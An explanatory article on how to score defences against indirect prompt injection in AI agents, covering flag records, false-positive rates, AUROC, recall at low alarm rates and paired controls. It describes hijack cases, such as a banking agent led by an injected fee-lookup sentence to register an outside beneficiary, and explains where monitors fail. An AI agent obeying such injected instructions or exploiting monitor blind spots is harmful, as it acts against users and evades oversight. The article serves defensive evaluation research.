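# Interpreting Defence Flags in Tests of AI Agents under Attack: False Positives, Confidence Calibration and Detection Delay

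## What is a defence flag, and when is it correct?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to search an inbox, read a web page, transfer money or run code. The model receives the user's request and proposes a tool call. Software executes the call and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then proposes the next call. A run is one execution of a task from start to finish, and a step is one tool call together with its result.

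Much of the text an agent's tools return was written by someone other than the user. Anyone who can email the user or edit a web page the agent will open can insert an instruction, and a language model does not reliably separate the material it works on from the instructions it follows. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs, includes a typical case. A user asks a banking agent to apply for a $10,000 loan and check the fees. The first two steps are ordinary. At the third, the fee lookup returns the $500 fee, followed by a sentence about a policy requiring applicants to send sensitive information to an outside address for verification. At the fourth, the agent registers that address as a beneficiary. This is a hijack, meaning that the agent acts on the injected instruction.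 Many injections cause no hijack because the model ignores or refuses them.

To test a defence against such attacks, researchers place injections in some runs, leave others clean, and record the defence's output on both. A flag is a defence's recorded judgement that an input, a step or a whole run is adversarial. Whether a flag is correct depends on which unit the testers take it to refer to and how they label units as attacks.

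### Kinds of defence that raise flags

The simplest kind is a text classifier, a small model trained to separate malicious instructions from ordinary text. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own defence with one of these, a fine-tuned version of the DeBERTa language model. The classifier scans tool outputs before the agent's model generates its next action, so it can't take account of how the agent responds.

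A large language model can also serve as the judge. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that first looks for the parts of the retrieved content that most influenced the agent's action. By default it keeps three windows of 210 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments in which a language model processes text). A judge model then receives the user's task, those windows, the agent's action and a list of written rules on what is and is not an injection. It returns brief reasoning, a yes or no and, if yes, the words it identifies as the injected instruction.

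A monitor of proposed actions checks what the agent is about to do. MELON, the defence that Zhu and colleagues propose, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral prompt, essentially a request to summarise the content. If a tool call in the real run closely matches one from the second run, the retrieved text probably caused it. MELON checks for a match after the model generates the call and before any software executes it.

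AlignmentCheck, a component of the LlamaFirewall toolkit, gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*). The model receives tool names and arguments but no tool results, so the injected text never reaches it. AlignmentCheck is both a judge and an action monitor, and such overlaps are common.

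A defence can flag only attacks that show up in what it reads. MELON, for example, compares only tool calls. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past it and found that 48 achieved their aim without a tool call, through the agent's written answer to the user, for instance by recommending an expensive purchase.

### What one flag record holds

A usable record of a flag has six entries. Suppose that a text classifier flags the fee lookup in the loan case:

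| Entry | What it holds | Loan case (values invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The text, tool call or run that the defence judged | Result of the fee lookup |
| Step | The item's position in the run | 3 |
| Score | The number that the defence gave the item | 0.9 |
| Threshold | The score at or above which the defence flags | 0.7 |
| Time | When the defence issued the flag | 14:02:07 |
| Effect | Whether the defence blocks or only logs | Logs |

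Defences differ widely in what their scores measure. MELON's score is a similarity between two tool calls, with a default threshold of 0.8, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of an attack. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on two language models. For one, the run's score was the highest probability that the model gave to any step being misaligned; for the other, it was the number of flagged steps.

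The absence of a flag is also ambiguous. A single check by AgentWatcher takes 8.2 seconds on average on an A100 graphics processor, and Wang and colleagues advise users to call it only before high-risk actions such as executing shell commands. When a defence is used this way, nobody can tell from a log that keeps only flags whether it cleared an unflagged step or never examined it. Testers who want to try another threshold afterwards also need the scores that fell below the original threshold.

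The last entry in the table is important because all three detectors in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues end the whole run as soon as they flag something, so no one can observe whether the agent would have followed the injection. Abbasi and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring finished runs, recorded without any defence in place, from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Their recall is therefore based on hijacks found afterwards and does not measure harm prevented.

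### Four outcomes and three rates

Take an invented test of 500 runs. The testers placed an injection in 100 of them (the attacked runs) and none in the other 400 (the benign runs). The defence gave each run one score:

| Score | Attacked runs | Benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 380 |
| Total | 100 | 400 |

With the threshold at 0.7, the defence flags the runs in the top two rows. That sorts all 500 runs into four outcomes:

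- 80 true positives, attacked runs with a flag;
- 20 false negatives, or misses, attacked runs without one;
- 20 false positives, or false alarms, benign runs with a flag;
- 380 true negatives, benign runs without one.

Recall is the share of attacked runs that the defence flags (80/100 = 0.80). The false-positive rate is the share of benign runs that it flags (20/400 = 0.05). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (80/(80 + 20) = 0.80). Recall and precision are equal here only because there are as many misses as false alarms. Precision depends on the attack rate, which is one run in five in this test, so the 0.80 figure does not apply where attacks are rarer.

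Some papers report accuracy, the share of all runs that the defence sorts correctly. Here it is 460/500 = 0.92, but a defence that never flags anything would reach 0.80.

Fifty runs in the invented test score exactly at the threshold, so whether they are flagged depends on the convention used. Abbasi and colleagues flag a run when its score reaches the threshold, and the counts above follow that rule. Zhu and colleagues flag a run only when the similarity exceeds the threshold. Under their rule, the same scores and threshold would give 45 correct flags and 5 false ones, for a recall of 0.45, a false-positive rate of 0.0125 and a precision of 0.90. This many ties are unlikely with finely graded scores but routine when a judge answers in round numbers or when the score is a count of flagged steps.

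### The unit: a piece of text, a step or a run

Published tests label units of very different sizes. AgentWatcher's judge has to return the injected words, so a tester can check its output against a specific piece of text. In TS-Bench, a benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), the unit is a single tool call that the agent has proposed but not yet executed. The defence receives the available tools and the history up to that point, and has to decide whether executing the call would create a risk. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses one verdict per run and counts a run as unsafe if at least one of its steps is unsafe. Its successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), also labels whole runs.

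A false-positive rate without its unit is close to meaningless, because many defences judge steps and testers then count a run as flagged if any step is. Abbasi and colleagues apply AlignmentCheck's released decision rule in this way. Let q be the chance that the defence flags a harmless step, and suppose that flags fall independently. A benign run of n steps then escapes without a flag with probability (1 − q)^n, and the run-level false-positive rate is

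1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each step independently has a q = 0.01 chance of a false flag, a run of 6 steps has a 5.9 percent chance of at least one, and a run of 20 steps has an 18 percent chance. In practice, false flags tend to cluster, because a document that looks suspicious once often stays in view for several steps, and this lowers the per-run rate. Longer runs still collect more false flags, so the same defence can have a false-flag rate of 1 percent per step and 18 percent per run.

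The same rule inflates recall. By the formula, a defence that flags one step in a hundred at random would flag at least one step in 5.9 percent of attacked six-step runs, and a run-level table would count all of those runs as true positives. In a more realistic case, an agent reads a newsletter at step 2 that urges the reader to confirm a subscription at once, and the classifier flags it. The actual injection arrives at step 5 in a calendar entry. The classifier scores it 0.05 and does not flag it, and the agent obeys it. The tester records a success because the run contains both an attack and a flag, but the defence missed the attack. An operator who acted on the flag would distrust the newsletter and keep the calendar entry.

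Pinjari and Saint-Germain guard against this by scoring detection and localisation separately. Detection scores measure only whether the defence can tell if a run contains a successful attack. Localisation scores measure whether it names the exact step at which the injection entered, and how well the steps it marks as hijacked overlap with the steps that really were. The overlap is the number of steps in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so a defence that marks steps 4, 5 and 6 when only 4 and 5 were hijacked scores 2/3.

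Pinjari and Saint-Germain's own data show that a run-level verdict can be correct without using any evidence of the attack. The way the runs were generated had accidentally tied many of the fictional users and companies to one category of run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain therefore tried a lookup that found the same fictional user and company among the training runs and predicted the most common category there. The lookup examined no actions or injected sentences, but it correctly sorted 86.1 percent of the test runs into attacked and not attacked. Always guessing the larger class would have been correct for 55.8 percent.

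### Injections that the agent ignores

Once the unit is settled, testers have to decide how to treat an injection that fails. Wang and colleagues give an example of their judge's output in which the user wants to pay an electricity bill, but the retrieved text contains an instruction to send money to a stranger's account first. The agent's proposed call is a query about a date, which the judge's reasoning describes as neutral. The judge's output is still yes, because the text contains an explicit command to transfer money.

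That flag is correct about the content, but it is a false alarm about the agent's behaviour at that step. A content detector should flag every injection that reaches the agent, while a hijack detector should flag only those the agent acts on. Testers therefore have to specify which kind of detection they are scoring.

Zhu and colleagues favour flagging only successful hijacks, not every injection attempt. They considered a simpler version of MELON that would flag whenever the second run, which omits the user's request, produces a tool call. They rejected it because many injected tasks fail to redirect the model, and they argue that flagging those failures would interrupt runs that were going well. This argument is sound for a defence that blocks, but weaker for one that only logs, because a security team would probably want to know about a failed attack in case the next message from the same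 sender succeeds.

Their choice also affects how other defences score in the comparison. One of their measures is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task. Zhu and colleagues point out that a perfect content detector would score 0 percent on this measure, because it stops the run at every injection.

AgentDoG labels a run unsafe only if unsafe behaviour is observable in it, so a run in which the agent ignores an injection counts as safe. But the "unsafe" class also includes harm that involves no attacker, such as when an agent hallucinates a fact or picks the wrong tool. High recall on that class therefore doesn't guarantee high recall on attacks.

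*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, labels each of 569 agent records as either safe or unsafe, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that resisted attacks fall into the safe class there as well. On the 414 records that involve injections, GPT-4o recognised 91.5 percent of the unsafe ones but called 58 percent of the safe ones unsafe. It may have judged those safe records poorly, or it may have reacted to injected text that was really there and been marked wrong because the agent had not obeyed it. A single label per record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

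AgentDrift was built to separate them. Each of its 71,024 steps carries one of four labels:

- benign, if the step serves the user's task;
- injection point, if the tool result contains an injected instruction on which the agent later acts;
- hijacked, if the action serves the injected goal;
- failed injection, if the tool result contains an injected instruction that the agent then refuses.

An injection point and a failed injection differ only in what happens afterwards. In 900 of the runs, the agent reads the injection and continues with the user's task for a while before taking one hijacked step. A defence that judges the tool result on arrival has no information about what happens later, so it would be unfair to expect it to tell the two labels apart.

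By default Pinjari and Saint-Germain count only successful attacks as positives and put failed ones among the negatives. Their software also offers the other definition, under which any attempt is a positive. They publish enough counts to work out what the choice does. Their baseline is a deliberately crude detector, a logistic regression on six surface features such as the number of outside recipients and of suspicious keywords. On the test runs it flagged 460 of 831 successful attacks, 42 of 225 failed attacks, 63 of 600 benign runs and 26 of 225 hard negatives, which are benign runs whose content resembles an attack. The flags stay the same in every row below:

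| Failed attacks count as | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negatives (the default) | 460/831 = 0.554 | 131/1,050 = 0.125 | 460/591 = 0.778 |
| Positives | 502/1,056 = 0.475 | 89/825 = 0.108 | 502/591 = 0.849 |
| Neither (left out) | 460/831 = 0.554 | 89/825 = 0.108 | 460/549 = 0.838 |

Counting failed attacks as positives lowers the baseline's recall by eight points and raises its precision by seven, from 0.778 to 0.849. Two papers could therefore report these different precision figures for the same detector. The baseline was trained on data that labelled failed attacks as negatives, and a detector trained under the other definition would behave differently.

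The effect can be much larger where most attacks fail. In the AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues used, attacks succeeded in 2,294 runs and failed in 4,987, and only 392 runs contained no attack. Positives make up 95 percent of all these runs if any attempt counts, but 30 percent if only successful attacks do. Abbasi and colleagues score the failed attacks separately, which seems the best option because it lets readers classify them to suit their own purpose. The "successful" label also needs care. In 101 of the 2,294 runs, the attack aimed to stop the agent from working, and AgentDojo labels such a run compromised exactly when the user's task remains unfinished. A run in which the agent got stuck for an unrelated reason would get the same label.

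The labels on benign tasks can also be disputed. On AgentDojo tasks without any attack, with GPT-4o as the agent, MELON raised nine flags, all counted as false positives. Zhu and colleagues found that in all nine cases the user had told the agent to fetch instructions from an outside source and carry them out without checking them, for example by completing every task on a to-do list at a web address. They argue that these are real security risks and that the flags were correct. A user who wrote the to-do list would disagree. Relabelling the nine flags as correct would lower MELON's false-positive rate on these tasks from 9.28 percent to zero without changing what it flagged.

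## Does the defence separate attacks from benign content?

A defence that flags every run has perfect recall. In the invented test of 500 runs, it would catch all 100 attacked runs but also raise a false alarm on all 400 benign ones. A tester who runs only attacks can't distinguish it from a defence that makes no mistakes, because the two behave differently only on benign runs.

A real model can flag nearly all attacks but also most benign content. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 language models could detect injections in web pages, using 9,175 attacked pages and 9,175 clean ones. With the pages in HTML, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 97.8 percent of the attacked pages and GPT-6 Astra about 96.5 percent (both calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates). But Haiku also flagged 66.9 percent of the clean pages, compared with 14.3 percent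 for Astra.

Some summary measures, including the common F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), hide the problem even when the test includes benign pages. On a test that is half attacks, flagging everything gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 0.667. Two of the 16 models, Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1 8B, scored below that in all three text formats that Chen and colleagues tried.

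A false-positive rate alone also can't show whether a defence separates attacks from benign content. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 2,707 benign and 991 malicious pieces of web text. One detector, a classifier trained on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), raised no false alarms but caught none of the attacks.

### Defences that answer only yes or no

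For a defence without scores, the simplest measure of separation is recall minus the false-positive rate, known as Youden's J. In the worked example, J is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A perfect defence gets 1. A defence that flags everything gets 1 − 1 = 0, one that flags nothing gets 0 − 0 = 0, and one that flags a random 30 percent of runs gets about 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. On the HTML pages, J is 0.31 for Haiku and 0.82 for Astra.

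Unlike precision, the difference does not depend on the share of attacks in the test. However, it gives recall and the false-positive rate equal weight. A defence with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.20 also scores 0.75, but most operators would find it much harder to tolerate than the one in the example. Both rates should therefore appear beside the difference.

A positive difference can also be due to chance, especially in a small test. A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce it. The tester keeps the flags unchanged, randomly reassigns the labels "attacked" and "benign" with the same number of each, and recomputes the difference. After repeating this a few thousand times, the tester counts how often the shuffled labels gave a difference at least as large as the real one. If this is rare, chance is a poor explanation.

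In the worked example, the defence flags 100 of 500 runs. A random shuffle puts about 20 of those flags on runs labelled "attacked", so the difference in flag rates is near zero, and about 95 percent of shuffles give a difference between −0.09 and 0.09. No realistic number of shuffles would produce a difference of 0.75. In a smaller test of ten attacked and ten benign runs, a defence that flags four attacked runs and one benign run has a difference of 0.30, but 15 percent of all possible shuffles give a difference at least that large.

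The shuffle has to match the design of the test. Ten attacked runs of the same task with the same injection are not independent, so their labels should move together as a block. Otherwise, chance will look like a less plausible explanation for the result than it is.

Passing the test rules out only chance as an explanation. The lookup that Pinjari and Saint-Germain tried on AgentDrift would pass easily, although it used only the names of fictional users and companies. Showing that the flags respond to the injection requires a different design, described at the end of this section.

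### The ROC curve and its area

When a defence gives scores, every threshold yields its own recall and false-positive rate. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name inherited from radar engineering) plots all of these pairs, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. To draw it, the tester starts with a threshold so high that the defence flags nothing and lowers it one score at a time. The worked example has three distinct scores and therefore four points:

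| Threshold | Attacked runs flagged | Benign runs flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.0125 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 400 | 1 | 1 |

Straight lines join the points to form a curve. If a defence's scores carried no information, its curve would follow the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A perfect defence's curve would rise up the left edge and run along the top.

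AUROC is the area under this curve. In the example it consists of three strips, each as wide as the step in the false-positive rate and as high as the average recall over that step:

- 0.0125 × (0 + 0.45)/2 = 0.003
- 0.0375 × (0.45 + 0.80)/2 = 0.023
- 0.95 × (0.80 + 1)/2 = 0.855

The total is 0.88. Comparing every attacked run with every benign run, a total of 40,000 pairs, gives the same number. Each of the 45 attacked runs at 0.9 outscores 395 benign runs and ties with 5. Each of the 35 at 0.7 outscores 380 and ties with 15, and each of the 20 at 0.05 outscores none and ties with 380. Counting each tie as half a win gives 45 × 397.5 + 35 × 387.5 + 20 × 190 = 35,250 wins, and 35,250/40,000 = 0.88. AUROC is therefore the probability that a random attacked run scores above a random benign one, with ties counting one half. A value of 0.5 means the scores order the runs no better than chance.

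AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the defence had output 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 instead of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.05, the AUROC would still be 0.88, so a high AUROC is no evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of attack. For a yes-or-no defence, the ROC curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area under it is (1 + recall − false-positive rate)/2. In the example, using only the yes-or-no flags at a threshold of 0.7 gives an area of 0.875.

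### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Suppose the operator of the defence in the example can tolerate false alarms on at most 1 percent of the 400 benign runs, which is four runs. Five benign runs have the defence's highest score, 0.9, so any threshold of 0.9 or lower exceeds the limit. At a higher threshold, the defence flags nothing and recall is zero. With a limit of 5 percent, the same scores give a recall of 0.80.

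An AUROC of 0.88 does not reveal this because 97 percent of the area comes from the third strip, where the false-positive rate runs from 5 to 100 percent. Few operators would run a defence in that range, so recall at a fixed low false-positive rate has to be reported alongside AUROC. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors on the outputs of agents' tools, gives recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate because a defence that screens every tool output processes far more benign outputs than injected ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses limits of 1, 5 and 10 percent, on the grounds that even modest false-positive rates can make a safeguard unusable.

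The recall of zero in the example depends partly on the choice not to interpolate. Software that interpolates linearly between the first two points would give a recall of 0.36 at a 1 percent false positive rate. To achieve that in practice, the operator would have to flag a random four-fifths of the runs that score 0.9. Reports should state whether they interpolate.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, an undated documentation page, describes a check in which a language model reads an agent's tool calls and their results, then returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the action conflicts with the user's goal. The version online in November 2025 gives results on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of them containing a misaligned action. With the small model gpt-4.1-nano, the check had an AUROC of 0.943 but a recall of 0.000 at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

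In the same row, precision was 0.982 at a recall of at least 0.80, which works out to about eight false alarms among the 500 benign conversations, or 1.6 percent. The check therefore caught at least four-fifths of the attacks at a false-positive rate of about 1.6 percent, but none at 1 percent. As in the worked example, the model probably gave its top score to more than five benign conversations, so no threshold could separate them from the attacks with the same score. The detector is fairly good for an operator who can accept a 2 percent false-positive rate, but moving the threshold won't make it usable at 1 percent.

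By March 2026 OpenAI had replaced the table with one that omits gpt-4.1-nano and uses 1,486 attacks, some from AgentDojo and some synthetic, but only 97 benign conversations. Three of the four models, including the default gpt-4.1-mini, have a recall of 0.0000 at a 1 percent false positive rate, despite AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. The fourth, gpt-5, reaches 0.58. The zeros are due more to the small number of benign conversations than to the models. One percent of 97 is less than one conversation, so the limit allows no false positives, and a single benign conversation with the top score is enough to bring recall to zero. The default model's precision of 0.9986 at a recall of 0.95 is consistent with only one or two false alarms.

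A good ranking can fail at a low alarm rate for reasons other than coarse scores. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied five text classifiers rather than agents. Each classifier sorts news articles into four topics and returns a probability for each topic. Yao and colleagues count an answer as hijacked when text added to an article changes it to a topic the attacker chose. The defence treats a low probability for the classifier's answer as suspicious. On four of the five classifiers, ranking answers this way separated hijacked from clean ones well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90. On the fifth, the AUROC of 0.55 was not distinguishable from chance.

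They then turned the ranking into an alarm by setting a threshold that at most 5 percent of clean answers would trip. They set it using 100 separate clean articles and applied it to 200 new articles. On the three systems in their main comparison, the alarm missed 51, 67 and 70 percent of one kind of hijack, although the AUROC for those hijacks was between 0.80 and 0.91.

The gap comes from how the clean scores are distributed. Suppose that 90 of 100 clean answers have a probability of 0.99, the other ten lie between 0.50 and 0.75, and every hijacked answer has 0.80. Each hijacked answer then has a lower probability than 90 of the 100 clean ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. But an alarm that may flag only five clean answers needs a threshold below 0.80, so it misses every hijacked answer. Yao and colleagues' data had a milder form of this pattern. Most clean answers were nearly certain,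 but the threshold fell among the few that weren't, at probabilities of 0.62 to 0.70, and many hijacked answers had higher probabilities than that.

The exact missed shares are uncertain. Yao and colleagues report intervals for individual systems that stretch from 21 to 100 percent, and they did not plan this measure in advance. Over four runs of the experiment, though, the estimates stayed between 42 and 76 percent, so the general finding doesn't depend on a single draw of articles.

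Monitors built for agents can also have a high AUROC yet miss many attacks when false positives are kept low. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that combine a model's internal activations with its visible behaviour. Their AUROCs on two data sets were 0.957 and 0.935, but with thresholds set for 5 percent false positives they caught 64 and 72 percent of attacks. The study had set a minimum of 80 percent in advance. For detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its own rules), *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.962 but a recall of 0.416 at a 1 percent false-positive rate. When attacks are rare, even a tolerable false-positive rate produces mostly false alerts. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.879 and raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2 percent of runs were attacked.

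*Beyond AUROC* distinguishes ranking failures, in which the scores don't put attacks above benign inputs, from operating-point failures, in which the order is good but the attacks still fall below the threshold needed to limit false alarms. Finer scores or a few corrected benign cases might be enough to fix an operating-point failure. No threshold will fix a ranking failure, such as that of the embedding classifier that caught nothing in WAInjectBench, whose AUROC was 0.52, close to chance.

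How far to trust recall at a fixed false positive rate also depends on how the threshold was chosen. *Passing the Test You Trained On* picks its 1 percent threshold on the same benign outputs that it then evaluates, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because an operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic. Yao and colleagues tested their threshold on a separate set of articles, where 4 percent of clean answers triggered the alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested its combined monitor on 762 new requests, where a threshold meant to give 5 percent false positives gave 2.1 percent, with a recall of 0.71. A report should therefore give both the intended and observed false positive rates.

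### Which attacks the recall covers

Recall is an average over the attacks that the testers included. Liu and colleagues make this visible by labelling whether each malicious text contains an explicit instruction to the agent. Some texts instead mislead the agent with a false statement, such as a wrong price, or with a misleadingly labelled form field.

Their strongest single text detector was PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction. It flagged only 3 of the 2,707 benign texts. Its recall, worked out from the published rates and counts, depends heavily on the selection:

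| Malicious texts | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 274 of 991 | 0.28 |
| With an explicit instruction | 274 of 601 | 0.46 |
| With an explicit instruction, pop-ups left out | 272 of 385 | 0.71 |
| Without an explicit instruction | 0 of 390 | 0 |

An abstract could report any of the four figures as the detector's recall. The pop-ups are an exception to the general pattern, because PromptArmor caught only 2 of 216 even though they contain explicit instructions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to other text in the pop-ups that obscures the instruction. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer judge might do better on the subtle attacks. But the other detectors in the comparison also missed nearly all of them, so the weakness is not limited to one model.

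Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, held the detectors fixed and changed the attacks. They gave each detector the raw text, with no agent involved, and used four collections of attacks with one shared pool of benign texts. Two language-model judges, one of them with four worked examples in its prompt, caught every AgentDojo attack without a single false alarm. On the other collections they did much worse:

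| Detector | AgentDojo | ASPI | SafeClawBench | AgentDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 100% | 76.3% | 50.0% | 63.2% |
| Judge with examples | 100% | 69.9% | 40.0% | 58.0% |
| Trained classifier | 96.0% | 29.0% | 14.6% | 45.2% |

None of the three detectors flagged any text in the benign pool, so the entire decline is in recall. A perfect result on AgentDojo, probably the most widely used benchmark of this kind, seems to be weak evidence that a detector will catch other attacks. The location of the attacks explains part of the decline. AgentDojo hides its injections in tool results, while SafeClawBench puts the attack in the user's prompt and ASPI puts it in the user's reply to a clarifying question. A judge that looks for foreign instructions in retrieved text could reasonably miss attacks in the user's messages, and an operator who worries only about indirect injection should give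 those attacks less weight.

Another drawback of the shared benign pool is that it seems to have been easy. The plain judge raised no false alarms on the pool, but when Liang and colleagues ran it inside five agents, it raised them on 3.2 to 9.7 percent of ASPI's own benign tasks, depending on the agent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the pool result counts single texts and the agent results count whole runs. A detector can look selective simply because the benign texts have little in common with the attacks.

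### Paired controls

A defence can separate attacks from benign items without reacting to any injection if they differ in topic, length or source. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing items of the same kind, such as malicious emails with benign emails. Different software had written their malicious and benign image captions. To check that the detectors weren't responding to style, they produced new benign captions with the program that had written the malicious ones. The text detectors still raised no false alarms.

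Matched pairs are a stronger test than categories. Chen and colleagues built 38,675 pairs, each with a web page containing an injection, a copy without it, and the same user task for both. Everything else that might set off a defence, such as buttons, help text and other legitimate instructions, is in both pages. If the defence flags the attacked page and passes its copy, the topic or layout can't be the reason.

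The injection might still not be the reason, because the attacked page also contains more text than its copy. A defence that reacts to any passage that doesn't belong, or simply to length, would do well on such pairs. BrowseSafe++ has no control for this. A third version of each task would supply one, with harmless text of the same length in the same place. Suppose that testers prepare 100 tasks in all three versions and obtain these invented results:

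| Version of the task | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean | 5 of 100 |
| Harmless text added | 15 of 100 |
| Injection added | 80 of 100 |

The injected and clean versions differ by 75 points, the full effect of placing the injection. The harmless addition and the clean version differ by 10 points, the effect of adding text there, whatever its content. The remaining 65 points, between the injection and the harmless addition, are the response to the injection's content, and this is the figure that supports a claim that the defence detects attacks.

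If the harmless text is a bland description while the injection is a command, a defence that flags every command will still pass. Harmless instructions are a stricter control, and defences often flag them. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that one detector with a near-perfect ranking had no threshold that reduced flags on attack-like benign text to 5 percent at a usable recall.

Pairs also let the tester count how often the defence flags both versions of a task, only one, or neither, which separate samples don't allow. Suppose that in 76 of the 100 tasks the defence flags only the injected version, in 4 it flags both versions, in 1 only the clean version, and in 19 neither. The totals are still 80 flags on injected versions and 5 on clean ones. But in the four tasks where it flags both, it raises a flag even without an attack, so those flags are weak evidence that it detected the injection. For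 the label-shuffling test, the tester now tosses a coin for each task and swaps its two labels on heads. Swapping makes no difference in tasks where both versions get the same verdict, so the test depends only on whether the 76 to 1 split in the remaining tasks could be chance.

When a defence outputs scores, the natural measure is the share of pairs in which the attacked page scores higher than its own clean copy. This share can be perfect even when AUROC is mediocre. For example, a busy page might score 0.6 clean and 0.7 with an injection, while a plain page scores 0.1 clean and 0.2 with an injection. The injection raises the score in both pairs, so the paired share is 1. But the attacked plain page scores lower than the clean busy page, so the AUROC is only 0.75. A defence in use applies one threshold to all pages and has no clean copies for comparison. The paired share shows whether the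 defence responds to injections, while AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate show how well that response separates attacked pages from clean ones when all pages share a threshold.

It is harder to make matched attacked and benign versions of an agent run than of a web page. Testers can give a text classifier the same tool result with and without the injection and change nothing else. But an action monitor is tested on the agent's actions, and two runs of the same task can diverge by chance before the injection arrives. Testers can limit this by replaying the same recorded steps up to that point and repeating each version several times from there. They should also compare the lengths of the runs, since an injection that adds steps gives the monitor more to flag by mistake.

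The source of the attacks still limits what a paired test can show. Most of the injections in BrowseSafe++ come from live websites, which is a strength, but Chen and colleagues found them among pages that a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had picked out. They then kept a page only if at least four of six votes by three language models identified an injection. Attacks that such models tend to miss were unlikely to enter the set, so recall on it is likely to be higher than recall on all injections on live websites.

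## How often is harmless content flagged, and what does it cost?

The choice of attacks limits what recall can show, and the choice of benign texts limits a false-positive rate in the same way. *Passing the Test You Trained On* ran 15 detectors on several benign pools. To get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, it replayed the correct tool calls for every task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service, with no language model and no injections. A third pool held passages from software documentation, business emails and web pages. Four of the detectors flagged these shares at their default thresholds:

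| Detector | General text | AgentDojo outputs | τ-bench outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Across all 15 detectors, false-positive rates on ordinary text did not predict those on tool outputs. For example, a team that compared ProtectAI v2 and Sentinel on ordinary text would pick the wrong one for an agent. The detectors ranked fairly similarly on the two agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean the same order).

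Format accounts for part of the difference. AgentDojo returns its records as lists of named fields. When the study removed the field names, the false-positive rate of the detector PIGuard fell from 20.0 to 6.7 percent, while its recall barely changed. Chen and colleagues report that the false-positive rate of one small trained detector on web pages ranged from 1.35 to 7.40 percent, depending on whether it received them as HTML, Markdown or an accessibility tree (the simplified outline that screen readers use).

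The false positive rate also depends on the type of content. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the detector DataSentinel flagged 7 of 1,502 harmless pieces of interface text but 6 of 173 harmless emails and messages. Its overall rate of 1.1 percent is therefore too low a figure to use for an email agent, although six flags are too few for a precise estimate.

### Benign text that contains instructions

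Legitimate content often contains instructions. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker and receives advice to use the active voice. The advice is an instruction from outside, but it serves the user's task. Jia and colleagues call such instructions aligned, and those that try to override the task misaligned.

For each of the 80 agents in their benchmark, GPT-4o wrote about 200 tool responses with misaligned instructions, 100 with aligned instructions and 100 with only information. DataSentinel flagged 48 percent of the benign responses (those with aligned instructions or only information) in the entertainment domain and 46 percent in the language domain, but at most 6 percent in each of the other six. Because these rates combine the two benign types, 48 percent could mean that the detector flagged nearly every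 response with aligned instructions and almost none of the others, or that it flagged about half of each type.

Many benchmarks can't reveal this problem because they contain few helpful third-party instructions. Li and Wen (2026) list this shortage in *AgentDyn* as one of three fundamental flaws of existing agent security benchmarks. Their own benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and includes third-party instructions that help the agent with its task.

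### Benign text with words typical of attacks

A text can also resemble an attack without instructing the agent to do anything improper. For example, a programmer might ask whether it is safe to ignore a warning, and the word "ignore" is common in injections. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a set of such prompts, called NotInject, to measure how often detectors flag harmless text because of these words alone.

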